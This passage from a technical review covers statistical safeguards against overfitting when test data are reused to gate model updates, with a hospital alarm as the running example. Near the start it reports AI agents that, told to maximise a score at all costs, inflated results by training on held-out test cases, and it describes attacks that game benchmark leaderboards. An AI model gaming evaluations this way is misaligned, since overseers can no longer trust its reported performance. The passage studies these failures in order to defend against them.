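If an agent makes at most 50 attempts, beats its own best at most seven times and learns only whether each attempt set a new best, there are about 14 million possible records of its results. This limits the error to 4.7 points on 5,000 cases. The attacker with 400 sheets learns 400 separate yes-or-no facts, so there are $2^{400}$ possible records. On 1,000 cases, the limit is then 37 points, which does not rule out the 19-point error.

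The limit for the 32-token descriptions is also loose, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens could encode more than 500 yes-or-no facts, which is more than the attacker needs. The explanation therefore depends on the descriptions being ordinary technical shorthand, which they were.

The same agents overfitted badly under other conditions. The researchers told them to maximise the score at all costs and gave them access to the reused cases. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the reused set was more than 10% better than on the hidden one. Often the agents had trained on the test cases, which withholding the data would have prevented, so these results are weak evidence of what the agents could have learned from scores alone.

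Bertran and colleagues cite a large 2025 reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer of an older form of automated search, in which programs look for good training settings. Overfitting to the tuning data was common but usually mild, though in some cases it led the program to choose settings worse than the defaults.

### Thousands of attempts with detailed feedback

The agents in these experiments worked towards one score, for up to several hundred rounds in Bertran and colleagues' work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that a conventional agent gets through 1 to 20 versions a day on heavy computing tasks. At that rate per processor, their own eight-processor system would get through 24 to 480 in three days. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) tested the effect of tens of thousands of submissions.

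They attacked four benchmarks for language models, each of which combines scores on five to ten tasks. They submitted routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing language models. Each router chose between the two by a random rule. Because the benchmarks' archives contain every model's result on each question, scoring a router took almost no computation. Finally, they built a router that sent each question to the model that most of the retained rules would have picked. This is the majority vote from 2015, with random rules in place of random answer sheets.

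Allouah and Duchi had split the questions beforehand into a reused part and a held-out part. They counted a *false winner* whenever the final router ranked first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. They also compared two kinds of feedback. One gave the attacker an overall score only when a router set a new record. The other gave the router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all tasks and better on one. They ran each attack 250 times.

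| Benchmark | Routers submitted | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

On average, 48.5% of the attacks produced a false winner with overall records, and 95.2% did with task scores. No final router came first on the held-out questions.

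Task scores are more dangerous because they weaken the protection that Blum and Hardt described. With a single score, new records soon become rare, so most submissions reveal nothing. With ten task scores, a router that is mediocre overall can still have the best combination of results so far, and the attacker learns from it. In their theoretical analysis, Allouah and Duchi let users weight the tasks as they like and ask only for the best score so far under each weighting. For a fixed number of tasks, the amount of test data this requires grows with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. It grows with $\sqrt{k}$ once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of $\log k$.

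Requiring a clear improvement before releasing any feedback reduces false winners, but less so when there are scores for several tasks. With a required margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% for the single score but only to 66.8% for task scores. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also hid some real improvements.

Ordinary development doesn't involve submitting 32,768 random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it runs into the problem. However, the attack needed no skill and no access to the questions' answers, and only its last submission depended on the feedback. The reassuring findings from 2019 therefore extend to agents that make up to a few hundred attempts on thousands of cases and see a single score, but not to agents that make thousands of automated attempts with detailed feedback. The only measurements here of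 such heavy reuse come from attacks, so a developer who relies on a reused test under those conditions is making an assumption that nobody has checked.

### When reuse is dangerous

The size of the test set matters only relative to the number of attempts. If the hospital tested one candidate a month on the same 400 cases, it would give out 12 results in a year, and a majority-vote attack with 12 random sheets would score about 55%. An agent that submitted a version every half hour would reach 400 attempts in just over eight days, enough for the attack to score 79%. Ordinary development would inflate the score much less than the attack in both cases, but the agent's score could be inflated far more than the monthly developers' score.

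Detailed feedback splits a small test set into even smaller groups. If the testers reported the alarm's accuracy on each of eight wards, as developers would like, each figure would be based on about 50 cases and have a standard error of about 5 points. Developers would then have eight noisy numbers to try to improve in every round, and a change that helped on one ward by luck would look like a targeted repair.

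A developer who changes the alarm because nurses have reported a fault has a reason to expect a benefit beyond the 400 cases. There is no such reason when a program makes random changes and keeps whatever raises the score, and the program will also try useless changes much faster than the developer in the earlier example.

Reusing test cases can also make a gate reject good candidates. Suppose ten useless changes have raised the incumbent's score on the 400 cases by 4.4 points, and another team then builds, without using those cases, a candidate that is truly 2 points better. On the reused test, this candidate will on average score 2.4 points below the incumbent, so the hospital would probably keep the worse model.

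## Getting more promotion tests out of limited data

The safest rule is to test each candidate on cases that nobody has used before. Earlier results can't have tuned the candidate to those cases, so an ordinary hypothesis test is valid however much the developers learned from previous rounds. The testers can also tell the developers everything afterwards, including which patients the alarm missed, because those cases will never be used in a promotion test again. The hospital follows this rule when it labels 400 new validation cases a month and gives them to the developers after each decision.

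### The price of new cases every time

Twelve monthly tests of 400 labelled cases each require 4,800 cases a year. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read one patient's notes, labelling all 4,800 takes 800 hours. Daily tests would need 146,000 cases a year. Developers may also be tempted to pool the cases, because a score on all 4,800 would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2 points for a score on 400.

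Since 2014, researchers have tried to reuse one data set for many tests by limiting how much each result reveals about the data. If every test uses new cases, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of tests, but in theory it grows only with the square root of that number if testers reuse the data and add random noise to each result. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, compared the proven guarantees for reuse with those from simply splitting the data and using a new portion for each test. The guarantees for reuse were better only when both the data set and the number of tests were large.

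### Thresholdout

The best-known of these methods is *Thresholdout*, also called the reusable holdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Developers may do what they like with a training set, but they can consult the holdout set only through an algorithm. Its operators first choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each model that the developers submit, the algorithm takes these steps:

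1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with T plus a random number.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score, which the developers already knew.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score plus some new random noise, and lowers the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

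When a model does about equally well on both sets, the developer learns only that the scores are close. With a threshold of 4 points, the algorithm would usually have hidden the lucky gains from the developer who tried ten useless changes and kept each one that raised the score by a few cases. A gain of five cases in 400 moves the score by only 1.25 points.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for protecting personal data. With the noise added, replacing any one case in the holdout set would hardly change the probability of any answer. A model built using the answers can therefore depend only slightly on any one case, so the developers cannot fit it to the holdout set's peculiarities.

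Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ submissions lies within $\tau$ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the holdout set has on the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

cases. The number of submissions appears only inside logarithms, so it can be enormous. What costs data is B, the number of times the developers may submit a model that has overfitted to the training set.

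"On the order of" omits a large constant, however. Suppose the hospital wants 100 answers, all within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, and allows for ten overfitted models. With the constants from the proof, it would need about 55 million holdout cases. It could get the same assurance from 100 separate sets of about 1,660 cases each, or 166,000 in total.

The method works far better in practice than its proof guarantees. In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, a simulated analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier from the votes of the 500 strongest. No classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data, but this one scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst instead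 consulted the holdout set through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, there was essentially no overfitting to the holdout set. In another version, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, enough for a perfect analyst to reach about 61% accuracy, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. The experiment ran Thresholdout with a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work on one kind of mistake but doesn't guarantee that it will work on others.

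Thresholdout's coarse answers are also a problem for a promotion gate. A threshold of 4 points is fine for detecting severe overfitting. But a candidate and an incumbent usually differ by a point or two, and Thresholdout would often return both training scores, without showing the testers which model does better on the holdout data.

Rogers and colleagues proposed a variant called *Guess and Check*. Any method can supply a guess, made up of an estimate and a margin of error, which the algorithm checks against a holdout set. If the guess passes, the developers get it back unchanged. If it fails, they get a rounded holdout score, and every later check becomes stricter to compensate for what they have learned. In simulations with up to 40,000 questions, this method gave valid margins for more questions than splitting the data did when there were at least about 2,000 cases. In one run on 30,000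 cases, only 4 of the 40,000 guesses failed. However, only about 200 of the questions used earlier answers in a way that was difficult for the method, and developers who adapted at every step could use up the holdout set sooner.

### The Ladder

Competition organisers need an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt used this to design the *Ladder* algorithm, which compares each new score with the best one on display. If the new score is better by more than a step size the organisers choose, the algorithm rounds it to a multiple of the step and displays it. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so the competitor learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

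Scores lie between 0 and 100%, so with a step of 5 points there can be at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions people make. A short list of when each improvement came and the resulting score therefore records all the feedback, which limits how many different models the feedback could have led to. Bertran and colleagues later applied the same counting argument to AI agents.

Blum and Hardt's theorem implies that the Ladder, with a step of 5 points, keeps the displayed best score within 10 points of the true best with 95% probability if there are about 46,000 cases for 400 submissions, or 67,000 for 40,000. With ordinary scores, the majority-vote attack would inflate a result by 10 points after 400 submissions on 4,000 cases, or after 40,000 submissions on 400,000 cases. The number of cases the Ladder's guarantee requires therefore starts high but rises slowly with the number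 of submissions, which suits a public competition better than a hospital that tests a dozen versions a year.

The step size is hard to choose, because a large step hides real progress and a small one accepts improvements that are due to luck. Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a fixed step, which displays a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant. Their attack biased this version's scores only slightly. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this test shows that the Ladder does not harm honest competitors, but the evidence that it helps comes from the attack.

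### Reporting only pass or fail

A promotion gate needs even less information than a best score. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) proposed that the holders of the test data report only whether a hypothesis passed, without a score or p-value. They wrote for scientists searching for a few true findings, but the hypothesis can also be that a candidate model is better than the incumbent.

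Suppose the hospital uses one test set until the first candidate passes and then retires it. Every result before that is "fail", so the developers could have listed their candidates in advance by assuming each one would fail and deciding what to try next. The testers therefore need to correct only for the number of candidates on that list, even though the developers adapted to the results. To keep the chance of any false approval in ten tests to at most 5%, they allow each test a 0.5% chance of false approval. Dividing the permitted error equally among the tests is called a *Bonferroni correction*.

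If the set remains in use until $k$ candidates have passed, the developers' list can branch at each pass. Nakkiran and Błasiok show that with $s$ tests, each of which would pass an inadequate candidate with probability $p$, the chance of any false approval is at most

$$s^k p.$$

For ten tests and two passes, the testers would therefore run each test at 0.05%. The same bound holds with passes and failures swapped, if nearly all candidates pass and the testers retire the set after $k$ failures. The Generic Holdout is a useful alternative to Thresholdout for developers whose models often fail, because each overfitted model uses up some of Thresholdout's budget, while a long run of failures weakens the Generic Holdout very little.

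The drawback is that the developers don't learn why a candidate failed, or how much a successful one improved on the incumbent. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small dataset to calculate p-values for the hypotheses that pass.

Renggli and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of counting into a tool called ease.ml/ci, modelled on *continuous integration*, programmers' practice of automatically checking every change to their code. The developers specify a condition the new model must meet, how reliable the answer must be and how many tests they plan. The condition might be that the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one. The tool calculates how many labelled cases this requires and indicates when the planned tests are used up and a new set is needed. The number of cases also depends on who sees the results and whether the set stays in use after a pass. If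 the results go to someone outside the development team, or if the developers retire the set after the first pass, the tool corrects for the number of tests. If the developers see every result and continue after a pass, it has to correct for every sequence of passes and failures that could have occurred.

### The tree of possible candidates

The number of such sequences grows quickly. The developers build their first candidate before they have any results. They may build one of two different second candidates, depending on whether the first passed, and one of four different third candidates. Ten tests therefore involve

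$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$$

possible candidates, of which the developers will ever build only ten. If the testers divide a 5% chance of false approval equally among all 1,023, each test runs at about 0.005%. A candidate then has to beat the incumbent by about 3.9 standard errors, compared with 1.6 in a single test at 5%.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, looked for less wasteful ways to divide the 5%. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA, which has to decide how makers of medical software may test their updates.

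Their main improvement is *alpha recycling*, named after the Greek letter statisticians use for the permitted error. When a candidate passes, the testers transfer its share of the error probability to later tests. This is valid because the guarantee covers the chance of making at least one false approval. If the candidate deserved to pass, its share is unused. If it did not, a false approval has already happened, and later tests cannot change that.

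The testers can also give more of the error probability to the sequences of results they expect. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues gave 80% of a successful candidate's share to the next test, 80% of the remainder to the one after that, and so on. If the hospital divides its initial 5% in the same way, the first test runs at 4%. The second runs at 3.2% after a pass and 0.8% after a failure. Developers who pass nine times in a row take their tenth test at about 0.5%, a hundred times the level under equal division. After nine failures in a row, the tenth test runs at 0.000002%, which almost no candidate could pass. Recycling therefore favours developers who submit only candidates they have good reason to trust, and the hospital must fix the rule before it knows whether its developers do so.

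Similarity between candidates allows further gains. If the second candidate answers nearly every case as the first did, it has little chance of passing by luck where the first failed. The testers can measure the correlation between the candidates' results on the test set and relax the threshold accordingly, without increasing the total chance of a false approval.

The same idea helps with the candidates that the developers never built. Before testing starts, they file an exact plan for updating the model, such as refitting it each month on all available data with fixed settings. The testers also build the planned versions and run them on the test set, but they keep the results secret and never promote those versions. The closer a real candidate stays to its planned counterpart, the less the developers can have exploited earlier results, and the smaller the correction needs to be. If they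 followed the plan exactly, ten tests would need a correction for about ten models instead of 1,023.

### How much power the corrections regain

Feng and colleagues tested these methods in two simulations and on hospital data. They allowed a 10% chance of any false approval, twice the level in the examples here.

In one simulation, the original model was already the best possible, so every approval was a mistake. A developer made up to 50 changes, tested them on the same 100 cases and continued in whatever direction had passed before. The testers reported only pass or fail. When they ran every test at a 10% significance level without a correction, they approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. By the end, they had concluded that the model's AUC was at least 0.02 higher, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random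 patient with the condition than to one without it.) Reporting only pass or fail offers little protection unless the testers also correct for repeated testing. All the corrected methods kept the chance of approving at least one inferior model within 10%.

In the other simulation, an honest developer refitted a model as new cases came in and submitted up to 15 versions for testing on the same 800 cases. Most of the updates were real improvements.

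| How the testers divided the permitted error | Updates approved, on average |
|---|---|
| Equally over the tree | 2 |
| With recycling | 4.5 |
| With recycling and the correlation between candidates | 5 |
| With recycling and a plan filed in advance | 5.5 |

Most of the gain came from recycling. The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the filed plan and 0.75 with equal division, so the gate under equal division was too strict and kept patients on a clearly worse model.

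For the hospital data, the researchers trained a model to predict dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care 30 minutes ahead. They began with 40 admissions, added more one at a time, and tested up to 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. To pass, an update had to raise the AUC and predict the right overall number of episodes. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then slowed down. The researchers drew new admissions at random from an existing database, so the patient population did not change over time. In a real hospital it may change, and the guarantee covers only the population the test set came from.

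### Labelling only the disagreements

All these methods save test cases by reusing them. Testers can also save labels by labelling only the cases on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree, because the other cases don't affect the difference in accuracy. In January's promotion test, labels for the 52 patients on whom the two versions disagreed would have been enough to show that the candidate got 20 more cases right than the incumbent, but not that it got 340 right in total.

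The saving grows as the models become more alike. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 6% of patients and is truly one point more accurate. It alone is right on 3.5% of patients, and the incumbent alone on 2.5%. Count each patient as +1, −1 or 0 according to whether the candidate alone is right, the incumbent alone is right, or the two agree. These numbers have an average of $g = 0.01$ and a variance of $d - g^2$, where $d = 0.06$ is the rate of disagreement. For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the required number of patients is

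$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(d - g^2)}{g^2} = \frac{6.18 \times 0.0599}{0.0001} \approx 3{,}700.$$

The testers run both models on all 3,700 patients but label only the 6% on which the models disagree, about 220 patients. If they instead tested each model on its own separate sample, the comparison would include sampling error from both samples. With an accuracy of about 80%, the variance would be $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, and each model would need about 19,800 labelled patients.

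Most of the reduction in patients comes from testing both models on the same cases, and the reduction from 3,700 labels to 220 comes from labeling only the cases where the models disagree. When the models disagree more often, the testers need more patients and must label a larger share of them. At January's disagreement rate of 13%, detecting the same one-point gain would take about 8,000 patients and 1,040 labels.

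The hospital would have to change its sampling to benefit. Its reviewers pick cases so that half are deteriorations, which requires first finding out what happened to each patient. The developers would also no longer inherit 400 labelled cases after each test, but would get a few dozen unusual ones.

### *Pay Only for Disagreement*

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) developed this idea into a procedure for live traffic. Testers state the largest loss of accuracy they would tolerate, such as one point, and run both models on incoming cases. The procedure then has a free stage and a paid one.

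In the label-free stage, the testers only have to show that the two models rarely disagree. If the models disagree on less than 1% of cases, their accuracy cannot differ by more than one percentage point, even if the candidate is wrong every time they disagree. In a simple version, 300 consecutive cases without a disagreement would give 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%.

If the models disagree more often, the testers label a random sample of the disagreements and weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection, so that the sample represents all the disagreements. They use these cases to keep a running confidence interval for the candidate's loss in accuracy. They declare the candidate safe if the whole interval is below the tolerated loss, or worse if the whole interval is above zero. An ordinary 95% interval would be wrong too often if the testers checked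 it every day and stopped as soon as they liked the result. Balachandran therefore uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true loss.

The guarantee holds however the testers choose which disagreements to label, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being labeled and they choose before they know the right answer. They can use another AI model to flag suspicious cases. If it flags the wrong ones, the testers waste labels, but the verdict is still valid. But if they label a case because a user has complained about it, they break the second condition and bias the result.

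The number of labels needed grows like $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\rho$ is the disagreement rate and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Balachandran proves that no valid procedure can do fundamentally better, and that testers who don't check where the models disagree need labels in proportion to $\rho/\varepsilon^2$.

Balachandran tested the procedure by replaying data several times through each of 715 pairs of old and new classifiers, with a tolerance of one point. In 56% of the runs with harmless updates that the procedure could certify, it needed no labels. Where the models disagreed on more than 1% of cases, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the testers labelled everything. The procedure raised an alarm within 5,000 cases in 651 of 660 runs with updates that had lost at least two points, and it raised no alarm in 2,406 runs with updates that had lost nothing.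 The 56% figure is high largely because many of the updates were minor changes, such as storing the same weights with less precision, that altered almost no answers. Among 70 further pairs of small language models, which Balachandran had fine-tuned in the ordinary way, some disagreed on as many as 31% of cases.

The procedure counts a candidate as "safe" if it is less than one point worse, so a candidate that has lost half a point can and should pass. Ten such promotions in a row would lose five points even if every verdict were correct. The procedure also needs answers that someone can mark as right or wrong independently of the model's confidence. Balachandran extends it to some scoring rules that use a model's numerical output, but not to free text that a judge has to grade. When the data drifted during a test, the intervals failed to contain the changing true value in 6.4% of runs under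 gradual change and 15.9% under sudden bursts. With the calculation restarted every 2,000 cases, the failure rate under sudden bursts was about 6.5% of the shorter periods.

The procedure also doesn't make it safe to reuse cases. Balachandran proves the guarantee for a series of updates, assuming that each test uses new traffic. The paper adds that tests may share traffic, because the error probabilities of the individual tests can be added up. That holds for candidates fixed in advance, but if the developers built a candidate after seeing an earlier verdict on the same cases, its test no longer has the error probability used in the sum, and the testers would again have to correct for the tree.

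### Cases or labels

The most efficient method depends on whether patients or labels are scarce. The table compares three ways to run ten tests with a 5% chance of at least one false approval. As before, the testers want 80% power to detect a one-point gain when the models disagree on 6% of patients, and they label only those patients.

| Plan for ten tests | Level of each test | Patients | Labels |
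|---|---|---|---|
| New patients for each test | 0.5% | 70,000 | 4,200 |
| One set, pass or fail only, retired after the first pass | 0.5% | 7,000 | up to 4,200 |
| One set, pass or fail only, kept for all ten tests | 0.005% | 13,400 | up to 8,100 |

The label counts for a shared set are upper limits, because different candidates may disagree with the incumbent about the same patients, and reviewers need to label each patient only once. If those disagreements involve mostly different patients, using one set for all ten tests takes about twice as many labels as using new patients for each test.

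A company whose model handles millions of requests a day can run both versions on new traffic using some extra computing time. If it labels only the cases where they disagree, it has little reason to reuse a test set, and it can tell its developers everything about each failure. A hospital that sees a few thousand suitable patients a year cannot find 70,000 for ten tests, so it has to reuse some patients' data, accept a less sensitive gate or propose fewer updates. If it reuses data, it should check how old the data are, since by the tenth monthly test the set would describe patients from the previous year.

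## Controlling errors over a long series of promotions

Testing every candidate on new cases keeps each test's error rate at the level the testers chose, but errors still add up over many promotions. If each promotion has a 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake becomes large over a long series.

Suppose that developers submit $G$ inadequate candidates and that each has a probability η of passing. If every test uses new cases, the gate rejects all of them with probability $(1-\eta)^G$, so the chance of at least one false approval is

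$$1-(1-\eta)^G.$$

With η at 5% and 20 inadequate candidates, that chance is about 64%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) calculate in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* that it exceeds one half after 14 candidates. Reducing η to 0.5% delays this until the 139th candidate, which an AI agent submitting a version every half hour would reach in three days.

The harm from a mistaken promotion depends on what the gate requires. The hospital's gate requires an improvement, so a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes 5% of the time, and promoting it takes some work but harms no patient. A candidate that is truly two points worse, and disagrees with the incumbent on 44 of the 400 cases, would pass only about once in 500 attempts. A gate that accepts candidates about as good as the incumbent offers much less protection against promoting a worse one.

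### Getting worse by acceptable steps

Developers often have good reasons to propose a version that is no more accurate than the last. It may need fewer laboratory results, cost less or be easier to interpret. A gate for such updates uses a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of accuracy the testers will tolerate. The term bio-creep comes from drug trials that use the same kind of test, where each new drug only has to come close to the previous one.

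*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, by the biostatisticians Feng, Emerson and Simon, examines bio-creep in software. Most of its examples use *sensitivity*, the share of patients with a condition whom the model detects, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it for whom the model raises no alarm. A candidate is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than the margin and at least one improves.

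Suppose the hospital adopts this standard with a margin of 4 points, and its alarm starts at 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. January's candidate loses 2 points of sensitivity and gains 1 point of specificity. February's candidate does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they lower both measures to 84%. If this pattern continues, both will be at 79% by the end of the year. Every verdict here is correct, so testing on more patients would not have prevented the decline. With real samples, false approvals would add to it.

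### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng, Emerson and Simon call the policy in this example Reset, because each promotion sets a new standard for the next candidate. Their Baseline policy always compares the candidate with the first version. Baseline would have stopped the alarm's decline in February, when the candidate was worse than the first version on both measures.

Baseline fails to prevent deterioration once the model has improved. If later versions raise both measures to 93%, a candidate with 86% on both still passes because it is better than the original, although it is 7 percentage points worse than the version in service. A manufacturer might defend this policy by pointing out that the law only requires a model to do better than care without it.

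The stricter policies require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. If every verdict is correct, no promoted version can fall more than one margin below the best level any approved version has reached on either measure. The old versions serve as a fixed standard that prevents a slow decline, and the recent ones serve as an improving standard that prevents a sudden drop.

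The testers compare a candidate with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. They don't need to divide the permitted error among these comparisons, even if there are many. A candidate that should fail is unacceptable compared with at least one approved version, and it can pass only if the comparison with the earliest such version gives the wrong answer. The chance of a false approval is therefore no higher than the error rate of that one comparison.

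The testers also have to limit errors across candidates. Feng, Emerson and Simon propose two ways to measure them:

- The *Bad Approval Count* is the expected number of false approvals within a window of time, such as the last 15 monthly updates. A false approval here is any promotion of a version that is unacceptable compared with some version approved before it.
- The *Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios* compare errors with progress. A *benchmark* is an approved version that the testers have also found to be better than the previous benchmark. One ratio counts false approvals and the other counts versions wrongly declared benchmarks. The policy keeps both low.

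In the modified form that the policy controls, the ratio for approvals must satisfy

$$\frac{E[\text{false approvals}]}{E[1+\text{new benchmarks}]}\le \alpha,$$

where $E$ means the expected number within the window and α is the chosen limit. Developers who achieve real improvements therefore earn a larger allowance for later tests, much as they do under alpha recycling. The formula counts benchmarks rather than promotions because a manufacturer could pile up promotions by switching back and forth between two similar models.

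If the limit on the Bad Approval Count is 0.2 for 15 updates and the testers divide it evenly, each candidate gets about 1.3%. That share becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. With an infinite window it would never become available again, and the tests would eventually become so strict that hardly any update could pass, a problem known as *alpha-death*. A finite window avoids this problem but gives no guarantee for the model's whole life. At 0.2 false approvals per 15 updates, 150 updates could produce two on average. Feng, Emerson and Simon concede that their policies cannot both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between.

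### How the policies performed

Feng, Emerson and Simon compared the policies in simulations of 50 runs each. The margin was 5 points on both measures. Reset and Baseline tested at a 5% level, and the two stricter policies each had a limit of 0.2 in a window of 15 time points.

In the first simulation, which lasted 200 time points, each candidate lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. In the second, candidates improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of getting worse and ten of getting better, up to time point 100. In the third, a developer refitted the same model 40 times to a growing dataset. In the fourth, which lasted 20 time points, each candidate was 4 points better on both measures than the last approved version.

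The table shows the sensitivity of the final version, with the average over the whole run in brackets. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Gradual decline | Ups and downs | Growing dataset | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% (78.8%) | 69.7% (69.7%) | 57.4% (57.4%) | 68.2% (68.2%) |
| Promote everything | not shown | 71.1% (76.2%) | 95.8% (92.2%) | 80.3% (79.0%) |
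| Baseline | 77.9% (78.1%) | 74.9% (76.6%) | 95.8% (84.5%) | 80.3% (77.9%) |
| Reset | 71.5% (76.1%) | 80.1% (79.1%) | 95.6% (84.0%) | 80.2% (77.1%) |
| All versions, limit on the count | 77.8% (78.4%) | 79.9% (78.7%) | 95.2% (82.5%) | 80.1% (75.3%) |
| All versions, limit on the ratios | 77.7% (78.4%) | 79.9% (78.7%) | 95.4% (82.5%) | 80.2% (75.7%) |

In the first simulation, the Reset policy replaced the model about nine times, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. In its worst window, Reset made 1.18 false approvals on average. Both stricter policies made none, and their final sensitivity was about one point below the original model's.

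In the second simulation, Reset had the highest average because it tests at a more lenient level than the stricter policies. Candidates' scores on the two measures apparently rose and fell together. A candidate that is worse on both is unacceptable even compared with its predecessor, so Reset had little opportunity to creep. Baseline did badly, with 6.3 false approvals in its worst window, because it kept accepting candidates that were better than the mediocre original but worse than the version in service.

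Strict testing has the largest downside when the developers are reliable. In the third and fourth simulations, nearly every candidate was an improvement, and the best policy was to promote everything. The stricter policies mostly caught up by the end but left patients with weaker versions for longer. (The text describing the fourth simulation reports a 4-point gap between the final versions under Reset and the ratio policy, but the tabulated values are the same.) Both strict policies stayed at or below 0.04 false approvals per window in all four simulations, far below the permitted 0.2, so they were more cautious than required.

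### When the population changes during the series

These guarantees assume that the order of the models stays the same. In a final simulation, the models' performance rose and fell in a regular cycle, and every candidate was worse on average than the incumbent. When the two rose and fell together, the policy with a limit on the count still made almost no mistakes.

But if their cycles were opposed, a candidate could look better for part of the cycle, and the policy replaced the model about 0.8 times per run. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original. The gap was 14 points at the last time point, but much of that depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Feng, Emerson and Simon say that controlling errors is extremely difficult in these conditions, because a promotion that looks wrong this month may look right next month. They recommend checking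 that the ranking of the models is stable before using either policy.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) takes a different approach by also letting the model decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. At each time point, the method uses results on recent labelled cases to divide decisions among the approved candidates and the option to decline. It also adjusts how optimistic it is by giving more weight to approval strategies that have worked well so far. If the population changes by no more than a known amount at each step, the average loss stays below the penalty for declining plus a chosen margin.

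This guarantee covers average performance, so individual promotions can still be mistakes. It is also only as good as the alternative to making a prediction. At the hospital, declining to predict would leave the patient to the nurses' ordinary checks. If those checks miss many deteriorations, a limit based on how well they perform also permits a poor model.

### An error budget without an end date

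Testers who know that they will run 12 tests can give each one a twelfth of the error budget. If a gate has no planned end, the shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Sun and colleagues make them proportional to $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the number of the test. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the shares

$$\delta_r = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

add up to the total budget δ. The chance of at least one false approval cannot exceed the sum of the chances in the individual tests, so it never exceeds δ, however many candidates the developers submit.

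With an error budget of 5%, the hospital would run its first test at a significance level of 3.0%, the twelfth at 0.02% and the sixtieth, after five years, at 0.0008%. To have the same power as a single test at the 5% level, the twelfth test would need about 3.1 times as many cases and the sixtieth about 4.3 times as many. This growth is slow enough to be manageable for testers who can easily get more cases.

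But the hospital has only 400 a month. In the twelfth test under this budget, a candidate that is truly two points better would pass about one time in a hundred, compared with one time in three in a single test at 5%. The hospital would avoid false approvals by promoting almost no candidates.

### Continual validation

Simulation can remove this shortage in fields where testers know how to generate realistic data. Sun and colleagues use it to test AI analysts, which are agents that analyse data and report a conclusion. In their main example, the analyst decides whether a generic drug is *bioequivalent* to the original, meaning it delivers about the same amount of the active substance to the body. The usual criterion is a ratio of the two amounts between 0.80 and 1.25.

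Such analysts change often, and a change can have large effects. In an earlier experiment that Sun and colleagues cite, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised a hypothesis-testing agent's estimated error rate from 8.2% to 78.0%, against a target of 10%.

The analyst makes a *false claim* (a Type I error) if it declares two drugs equivalent when they are not. The gate makes a *false approval* if it promotes a version of the analyst that makes false claims too often. Sun and colleagues want the chance of a false claim to be at most 5% in each study, and they set an error budget of 0.5% for the chance that the gate will ever make a false approval.

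They call their procedure *continual validation*. It handles each update as follows:

1. The testers freeze the candidate.
2. They fix a list of scenarios that differ in features such as the number of volunteers, the dropout rate and the variability of the drug. If the candidate uses a kind of information that the existing scenarios do not vary, they add new ones.
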